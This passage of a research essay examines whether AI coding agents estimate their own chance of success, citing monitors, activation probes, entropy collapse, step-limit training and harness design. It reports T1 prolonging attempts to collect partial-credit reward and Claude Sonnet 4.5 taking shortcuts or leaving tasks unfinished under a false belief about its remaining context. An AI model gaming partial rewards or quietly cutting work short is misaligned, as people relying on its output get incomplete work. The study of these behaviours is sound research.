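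Outside monitors have the same problem. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to predict failure from a coding agent's last three actions, their results and the step number. The training data came from 4,867 finished tasks, and every step of a failed attempt counted as an example of failure. The monitor checks the agent at step 5 and every three steps after that, and stops it if the predicted risk of failure is too high.

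At step 5, the trained monitor had an AUROC of 0.64 on attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna at SWE-bench Verified, up from 0.49 before training. Over whole attempts, with steps compared at similar levels of spending, it scored 0.62. GPT-5.6 Luna itself scored 0.60 when it read the same excerpts, so the agent's own model had no advantage over a much smaller one that had learned from outcomes. A more capable model can do better, though. On attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger Claude Opus 5 scored 0.75, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 itself and 0.56 for the small monitor.

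When the signal is modest, a monitor can intervene only cautiously. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor kept 99% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful attempts but stopped only 5% of the failing ones, which lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, a version built on a coding model stopped 35 of 69 failing attempts. The main version lowered the cost per solved task on that benchmark by 24%, but it also stopped 28% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Its developers had used a different set of tasks to set the threshold, aiming to stop at most 5% of successful attempts.

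Each agent attempted each task only once, so these figures can't show whether StopLoss recognises failing attempts or hard tasks. Recognising either could save money. In replays with a fixed token budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping attempts early became worthwhile only when the AUROC among attempts at the same task was roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to allocate tokens to worked better than only stopping attempts early.

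### Estimates in a model's activations

A model's activations might contain a better estimate of its chance of success than the one it states. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small predictor trained on the activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using activations from just before it began to answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probes' average AUROC on three sets of mathematics problems was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words in the problem.

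The study also used problems whose difficulty for human students was known. The models' activations contained separate information about human difficulty and the models' own success rates. Human difficulty was easier to predict from the activations, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' success rates.

The estimate became harder to read as models reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so part of the information was still there in a more complicated form. The result should also be harder to predict when more of the work happens after the prediction.

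Coding agents have similar information during long tasks. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports probes that could detect whether the current program was correct and predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested activation probes on attempts from the same project, and found that early in an attempt the probes were close to chance at distinguishing success from failure on the same task. Some of this apparent foresight may therefore be knowledge of which tasks are hard.

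A probe shows that the information exists, but not that the model uses it. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tested whether the model uses the information by removing it. Less than 1% of the coordinates in a layer were enough to predict success. Setting the top 1% to zero in the second layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. Removing a random 1% had no such effect on mathematics accuracy.

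This is weak evidence that the model reasons with an estimate of its own success. The same coordinates may also be involved in other computations that mathematics depends on, and Xu and colleagues caution that they may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values. The study also found such coordinates in ordinary instruction-tuned models, so training on final outcomes doesn't seem necessary to produce them.

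To see whether reinforcement learning creates or sharpens a model's self-estimate, researchers must probe the same model before and after training. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) probed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at every step of a GRPO run in which it improved from 64.7% to 76.2% on a mathematics test. Information about how hard humans find problems stayed as readable as before or became more so, while information about how hard language models find them became up to 50% less readable in some layers.

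The experiment doesn't settle whether training damaged or improved the model's knowledge of its own limits. The second kind of difficulty came from other language models' results on a public leaderboard, and those scores stayed fixed while the model improved. A model that had learned to track its own success rate might well track those scores less closely, because they no longer described it.

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a clearer change in a maze experiment. They identified a direction in the activations of Qwen3-4B that separated good outcomes from bad ones. In each maze, an unavoidable wind carried the agent onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points, sometimes after an announcement. In predictions of the reward still to come, the direction contributed 3% of the explained variation before reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO and 38% afterward.

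In this one training run, reward training strengthened an internal signal related to value and made the agent's choices rely on it more. When the agent knew where the wind would take it, it moved differently before a good outcome than before a bad one. Removing the signal's direction from three layers shrank that difference by 2% before training and by 19% after it.

This signal falls short of an estimate of the agent's own chance of success. The future rewards in the test came from a reference calculation that was the same for every model, so they didn't include the agent's own tendency to make mistakes. The direction also gave different readings for the same outcome depending on whether an announcement had come first. A self-estimate would have to fall when the agent became less reliable in an unchanged maze.

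*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method that learns during reinforcement learning to predict the reward from the model's own activations. The training algorithm uses this prediction as the baseline for updates. The method keeps learning as the model changes, so its predictions can stay current, but the agent doesn't consult them when choosing an action.

### Reasoning effort and the chance of success

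An agent's behaviour might reveal an estimate of its own chance of success that it never states. For example, it might give up early on problems it will probably fail. Whether it should depends on how effort is penalised. If every 1,000 tokens of reasoning carry a penalty worth 1 percentage point of success, the agent should continue only while the next 1,000 tokens are likely to add more than 1 point to its chance. It would then use few tokens on easy or hopeless problems and the most on those it could just about solve. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the agent has no reason to save tokens, even on a nearly hopeless problem.

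Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a fall in effort of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models increasingly large puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point the models used fewer tokens, although they were well below their length limits.

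Critics objected that some puzzles had no solution and others needed extremely long answers. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 32,767 moves for 15 disks. A model may stop early because the list is too long to write out, whether or not it could find the method. So a fall in effort could reflect an estimate of the chance of success, but it could also reflect a tendency to avoid very long answers.

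Most of the other evidence suggests the opposite, that agents put more effort into attempts that fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that humans find hard and on problems it was less likely to solve, especially at higher reasoning settings. It also spent more tokens on problems that were hard for humans but well within its own ability, which suggests that human difficulty predicts its effort better than its own chance of success does.

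Current coding agents also tend to spend more on failures. In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Liang and colleagues found that steps from failing attempts often came later and after more spending. An earlier analysis of 9,374 attempts, cited by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, found that a given agent's failed attempts were longer than its successful ones. The relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task, so an agent that works longer than others may be more likely to succeed.

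Long failures don't prove that an agent can't estimate its own chance of success. If an agent works until it finds a solution or reaches its limit, its failures will run longer than its successes however well it knows its chances, and without a penalty for length it has little reason to stop early. A more direct sign is whether it changes course when something goes wrong. In a preliminary study of single decisions by OLMo-3-7B, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that post-training made the model more likely to switch tools after a failure. But that switching is a response to evidence about the tool, and the model couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough to test whether reinforcement learning would make its switching more accurate.

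## Do learned habits keep up when the agent's reliability changes?

During training, an agent's habits can keep up with changes in its reliability as long as it still sometimes tries the investments it has mostly given up. After training stops, its habits can adjust only if the policy responds to evidence about its current situation, such as its own recent errors.

### A habit that should reverse during training

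In the earlier example, five steps of tests raise the chance of passing an obstacle from 85% to 90%, so they are worthwhile only if per-step reliability is above about 98.9%. If 50 steps of ordinary work come before the obstacle, the tests lower the success rate from 31.0% to 29.6% when per-step reliability is 98%, and raise it from 80.9% to 85.2% when it is 99.9%. An agent whose reliability improves from 98% to 99.9% during training should therefore first drop the tests and later resume them.

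On-policy training can produce both changes because every batch of attempts comes from the current policy. As fatal errors become rarer, the advantage of writing tests turns positive.

The speed of the change depends on how often the agent still writes tests. If it writes them with probability q, and a single parameter controls the choice, the average update is proportional to q(1 − q) times the change in success rate from writing tests. The factor q(1 − q) also appears in the simplest example from Schaul and colleagues, and at any given q it is the same whether the habit is fading or returning. Writing tests lowers the weak agent's success rate by 1.3 points and raises the reliable agent's by 4.3, so in this simple model the habit does not get stuck, and it returns in less than a third of the time it took to fade.

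The habit can almost stop changing if something else pushes q down further. Bad luck over several updates could do this, as could training on other tasks, which changes the same network. For the reliable agent, q takes about 76 times as long to return to 50% from 0.1% as from 10%. At 0.1%, only one in 125 groups of eight attempts includes an attempt with tests, so training may end before the habit recovers.

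### How falling randomness can freeze a habit

Researchers measure the randomness of a policy by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. With two options, entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely, 0.056 when one has a probability of 1%, and zero when one is certain.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports how entropy changed as eleven models from four families trained with GRPO and two other algorithms. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Performance R and entropy H fitted the formula R = b − a·e^H well, where a and b are constants. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, which a model reaches when it has no randomness left. So the last quarter of the improvement came while the models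 had little randomness left for revisiting earlier choices.

Some of this loss comes from the training settings. PPO and GRPO clip their updates, so once a token's probability has moved by a set amount, there is no further incentive to move it in that direction. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the limit on increases in probability lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it, even when the rewards are random. An agent could therefore stop trying an investment partly because of a clipping setting, regardless of the investment's value.

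Early choices matter more in long tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents that use tools for more than 75 turns. One early decision can determine which sources the agent trusts and which parts of the search it can still reach. In these runs, entropy sometimes dropped sharply before the reward reached the level the agent could eventually achieve. If entropy stays low and the reward has also stopped rising, the developers return to a checkpoint from before the fall and resume training with a larger bonus for randomness and a lower learning rate. *AEM* (2026) instead adjusts the credit for each response according to its entropy, and reports less premature loss of entropy and better final performance on household, shopping and software tasks.

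Low entropy is not always harmful. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on a mathematics test. Another method, Clip-Cov, is designed to preserve entropy, but a model trained with it fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and nearly all its attempts failed, which left almost no training signal to help it recover. *What Broke & Why* likewise describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy rose and fell repeatedly. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that entropy can also rise again during agent training, and attributes these eruptions to how similar an agent's valid attempts are in the model's internal representations.

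*RAGEN-2* (2026) separates two quantities that help to explain these mixed results: how much an agent's reasoning varies when it sees the same input, and how much the reasoning depends on the input. The same distinction applies to investments. An agent that writes tests in half of its attempts at every codebase varies its choice, but not in response to the codebase. If an agent instead always writes tests in difficult codebases and never in easy ones, the codebase completely determines its choice. This second agent may need no more exploration if it has learned the right rule. But if its reliability then changes, it has no attempts at the other choice from which to learn that the rule is out of date.

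### Training with gradually longer episodes

A step limit also makes early investments less valuable, because the agent may run out of steps before they help. Researchers can change a step limit far more easily than an agent's error rate, so experiments with limits show how habits respond to a controlled change.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web agents based on Google's Gemma 3 12B language model to imitate their own successful attempts. In a first experiment on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, they limited the agents to 5, 10 or 20 steps in training but allowed all of them up to 30 in evaluation. The agent trained with the 5-step limit learned quickly, but its performance then declined. It often stopped too soon, with plenty of steps left, because it kept the habit it had learned under the shorter limit.

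In the larger experiment, some agents trained with a fixed step limit. For another agent, the limit rose from 10 steps in the first round to 30 over later rounds. The table shows success rates on two sets of web tasks and, for the first set, how the length of attempts changed during training.

| Limit during training | Length of attempts | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 55.8% | 18.3% |
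| 10 steps throughout | Kept falling | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps throughout | Rose sharply | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | Fell, then rose | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The agent in the last row first learned short routes and later learned to explore. In one task, it had to find a recipe with enough good reviews. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it had found. When the step limit was higher, it went back to the list and compared other recipes. Greater skill alone probably doesn't explain the longer attempts, because the agent with the fixed 10-step limit also improved, but its attempts kept getting shorter.

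Starting with a high step limit worked badly. Shen and colleagues examined the attempts of the agent trained with a 20-step limit and found that it had at first learned to value going back and clicking random links. Imitating successful attempts gives credit to every action in them, including the useless ones, and longer attempts can contain more of these. The agent began to recover only after several rounds of training.

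The evidence is less clear on how quickly the limit should rise. In a smaller test, multiplying the limit each round gave a success rate of 32.25%, compared with 29.50% for adding one step per round. But that test had only 62 tasks, so the difference amounts to fewer than two tasks. The additive schedule had also reached only 20 steps after ten rounds, whereas the multiplicative one reached 30 by the third.

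*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with a search agent. With a limit of 10 turns, the agent improved faster at first, but then its performance collapsed. With 5 turns, training was stable, but the reward levelled off lower. Raising the limit gradually gave the best final result. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the search questions was 38.3% with the gradual method and 34.0% with ordinary training.

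These experiments show that continued training can revise a habit when the conditions that produced it change. But the only condition that changed was how long the agents could work, so the experiments don't show whether agents also revise their habits when their own error rate falls.

### When training and use differ

An agent's reliability can change suddenly when an operator changes its tools or harness. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 54.8% of them in the study's harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63.8% in the study's harness and 70.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The higher figures come from public leaderboards, so time limits and other settings may have differed too.

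As a rough illustration, suppose that each task takes 50 steps, each with the same risk of failure. GPT-5.4's scores in the two harnesses then correspond to per-step reliabilities of 98.8% and 99.5%. In the example at the start of this section, writing tests is worthwhile only above 98.9% reliability per step, so the model should skip them in the harness where it scores lower and write them in the other.

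The reward can also differ between training and use. Yang and colleagues trained T1, an agent with 122 billion parameters, on command-line tasks. It received a twentieth of a point for each check that its work passed, so it could increase its reward by continuing even if it would never finish the task. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, counts only complete solutions. After reinforcement learning, T1 took an average of 94.4 turns per task, up from 31.5. Its success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium-difficulty tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. On six tasks that it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40. The two models had different settings, and Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the reward caused the long attempts, though they had seen smaller models prolong their attempts under the same kind of reward.

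In another of their training runs, a fault in the harness changed the agent's behaviour. When an agent's context fills up, the harness asks for a summary of the work so far and removes the older text. In this run, the requested summaries didn't fit the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agent kept only a short fragment of its history. It repeated work it had already finished, the average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30, and more of these attempts hit the time limit.

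If each turn carried a 1% risk of a fatal error, the eight extra turns would lower the chance of avoiding one from 80% to 74%. An agent with such a poor memory would also gain more from saving notes to a file early and from checking whether it had already done a job. Training in the faulty harness could teach both habits, which would waste turns once engineers repaired the memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that some training can go toward coping with avoidable memory loss, but they didn't measure whether the habits remained after a repair.

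### Context anxiety

The best-known case of an agent misjudging its chance of finishing is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model often wrapped up its work too early when, by its own estimate, it was nearing the limit of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can draw on at once. Engineers call this context anxiety.

Cognition observed the behaviour when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Sonnet 4.5. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the new model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% but worked so differently that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. In Cognition's account, quoted in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near its token limit, even when it had ample room. Cognition's engineers wrote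 that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that its wrong estimates were very precise.

An underestimate of this kind can make an agent skip a worthwhile investment. Suppose the coding agent has 50,000 tokens left, needs 30,000 to finish the shop and could use 10,000 on tests. If it estimates that only 35,000 remain, it will skip the tests, which would be the right decision if the estimate were correct.

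Cognition fixed the problem by switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens, the size of the standard window. The model then stopped taking shortcuts, although it had no more usable room than before. Its behaviour therefore seems to have depended on an inaccurate estimate of the remaining room, whereas the web agent that kept stopping early after its limit rose behaved as if its stopping point were fixed. Cognition's published account describes what its engineers saw but gives no success rates for the two settings.

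Context anxiety is about the agent's remaining token budget, not its error rate. An agent could know exactly how many tokens it has left without knowing how likely it is to break the shop. The accounts from Cognition and Anthropic also don't identify a cause in training, so we can't tell from them whether rewarding only final success produced the behaviour.

Anthropic dealt with the problem by changing the harness. It first tried compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier text with a summary and the same agent carries on, but found that this wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks. It then switched to full resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a written handover from the previous one. Resets made the harness more complicated and used extra tokens and time.

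When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, it did not wrap up early as the earlier model had. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for the new model. The engineers had added them to compensate for the earlier model's weakness, and they stayed in the harness after the model changed. This comparison doesn't show an agent adapting to new conditions, because Opus 4.5 is a different model.

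Anthropic later reconsidered other precautions in the same way. In a harness for building complete applications, a separate agent checked the work after each stage. The tasks were close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do alone, and the checks caught important faults. Many of the same tasks were well within Opus 4.6's ability, so the checks were often unnecessary. Anthropic reduced them to a single pass at the end and kept them mainly for the hardest parts.

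The planning stage remained useful, however. Without a separate planning agent, Opus 4.6 started building without first writing a specification, and produced applications with fewer features. This is weak evidence that a more reliable model doesn't automatically make more early investments. The observation comes from one engineer's work on a few applications, and having fewer features isn't the same as having a lower success rate.

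### Learning from errors within an episode

If a policy has memory and can see its recent errors, it can use them to estimate its current reliability without more training.

Suppose a coding agent is equally likely to be working in a good or a bad harness and doesn't know which. In the good harness, it makes a visible, repairable slip on 2% of steps and an unnoticed fatal error on 0.2%. In the bad harness, the rates are 10% and 2%. After 20 steps, the probability that the harness is bad is 15% if the agent has made no slips, 50% after one slip and 84% after two.

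These probabilities can change the right decision. For example, an obstacle might lie 30 steps ahead, and spending five steps on writing tests might raise the chance of passing it from 85% to 90%. The agent should then write the tests if it has made at most one slip but not if it has made two, so a fixed habit would be wrong in one case or the other.

Outcome rewards can teach this rule if the training episodes include both harnesses. After two slips, the agent succeeds more often if it continues without tests, while after no slips it succeeds more often with them. If every training episode used the same harness, the number of slips would give no information about the harness, so the agent would have no reason to respond to slips.

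Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the general method in *RL²*. They trained a neural network with an internal memory on many randomly chosen problems, such as rows of slot machines with unknown payout rates. The network received its own past actions and rewards as inputs and kept its memory across several attempts at the same problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to experiment at first and later exploit what it had found. It could then adapt to a new problem using only its memory, with its weights fixed. On small slot-machine problems, it did about as well as algorithms that mathematicians had designed for them.

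A language model's context serves as a memory that can include its own errors. In puzzles by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where a tool had stopped working on some obstacles, GRPO taught a small model to draw roughly the right conclusion about the tool from one or two failures. The failures in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues were instead evidence about the model itself, and some models became more selective while others hardly changed.

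Newer models also seem to keep more useful notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes two models wrote while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 files, many of them records of what characters had said. Claude Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and ten organised files, one of which listed lessons from its own failures. Those lessons were about the game, such as which opponent to defeat quickly, not about how often the model made mistakes.

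An agent's ability to use stored information also matters, because room to continue helps little if the agent can't carry its findings forward. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic gave models different amounts of room for compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup.

A harness can also remove the evidence an agent needs to estimate its own reliability. The web agents trained by Shen and colleagues could see all their past actions but only the last three web pages, so they could no longer see an error message from ten steps earlier. A context reset hides past errors too, unless the handover mentions them. An agent that made 12 errors in its first 100 steps might then estimate its reliability without seeing any of them.

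Even a complete record can miss a fatal error, because an agent that has misread the request can build the wrong thing without any visible slips. The example leaves out this case because it assumes that visible slips and fatal errors become more common together.

### Game programs that expect an equal opponent

Go programs show what happens when a value estimate is based on the wrong level of skill. Programs such as AlphaZero learn by playing against themselves, so their value estimates predict who will win if both sides play equally well from then on. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones. A program trained only on games between equals will estimate that the stronger player is almost certain to lose, because its estimate doesn't account for the weaker player's later mistakes.

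This can lead to bad choices as well as bad predictions. Suppose the stronger side can play a solid move or a desperate trick. Against an equal opponent with the extra stones, the solid move might win 1% of the time and the trick 2%. Against the actual, weaker opponent, the solid move might win 50% of the time and the trick 35%. The program would choose the trick, although the solid move would be better.

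The habits an agent learns from outcome rewards reflect how reliably it carried out later steps during training. If it then becomes more reliable at those steps, it will undervalue plans that need many of them in a row.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains for games between players of unequal strength. In some of its training games, one side can search more moves ahead than the other, and the network receives the size of this advantage as an input. For a handicap game, the user can set that input to describe a weaker opponent. Engineers could train a coding agent similarly, by varying its error rate between episodes and stating the current rate in the prompt. The agent would then not need to infer its reliability from its mistakes, but someone would have to measure its error rate and keep the figure up to date.

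### A test that changes only the error rate

The most direct test would change an agent's error rate without retraining it, keep everything else fixed, and compare its early investments with the calculated optimum. The experiments above come close to this test, but Shen and colleagues changed the number of steps, Cognition changed the apparent size of the model's context window, and Anthropic changed the model itself.

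One way to run the test is to start with an agent that is very reliable on a set of tasks. During training, the harness would silently turn a small share of the agent's steps, including preparation steps, into fatal errors. The agent would train with only a pass-or-fail reward until its habits were stable. Researchers would then freeze its weights and lower the rate of added errors.

The choice of investments matters because an agent could react to a change in its error rate by preparing more or less for everything. The table gives predictions for three choices from the earlier calculations, all with a known, constant hazard. The first two rows show how investing changes the success rate. The third applies to a separate task in which the agent can stop and keep half the reward.

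| Choice | s = 0.98 | s = 0.99 | s = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 5 steps reading to cut the work from 50 steps to 40 | +3.9 points | +3.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Spend 5 steps on tests that raise the chance of passing an obstacle after 50 steps from 85% to 90% | −1.3 points | +0.4 points | +4.3 points |
| Most steps worth risking for the full reward | 34 | 68 | 692 |

An agent that weighs its own risk correctly should read the documentation at every level of reliability, but write the tests only at the higher ones. If it also stopped reading when it became less reliable, it would be showing general caution rather than a correct calculation. The third choice gives the most precise measurement, because researchers can vary the distance to the full reward and find where the agent stops.

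The result would also depend on what the agent knows, since an agent with no information about its new error rate can't adjust at the first step, however well it reasons. The researchers would therefore need to compare agents that receive no information, agents that see a record of several recent attempts, and agents that are told the new rate. If the agent changed its choices only when told the rate, it could use an estimate of its reliability but not work one out from its record. If it changed them after seeing the record, it could do both. If it never changed them, the researchers could resume training at the new error rate. A change after that would show that the agent had been following an outdated habit it could unlearn.

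The test would also have to distinguish an agent that doesn't respond to a change in reliability from one that had little incentive to respond. At s = 0.99, writing the tests adds only 0.4 points, so training may never have taught a clear preference. Comparing 0.98 with 0.999 would be more informative, because the best choice changes from skipping the tests to writing them, and more reward is at stake at both values than at 0.99. For the first two choices, the researchers could stop the test attempts early, because the agent decides whether to read or write tests within the first few steps.
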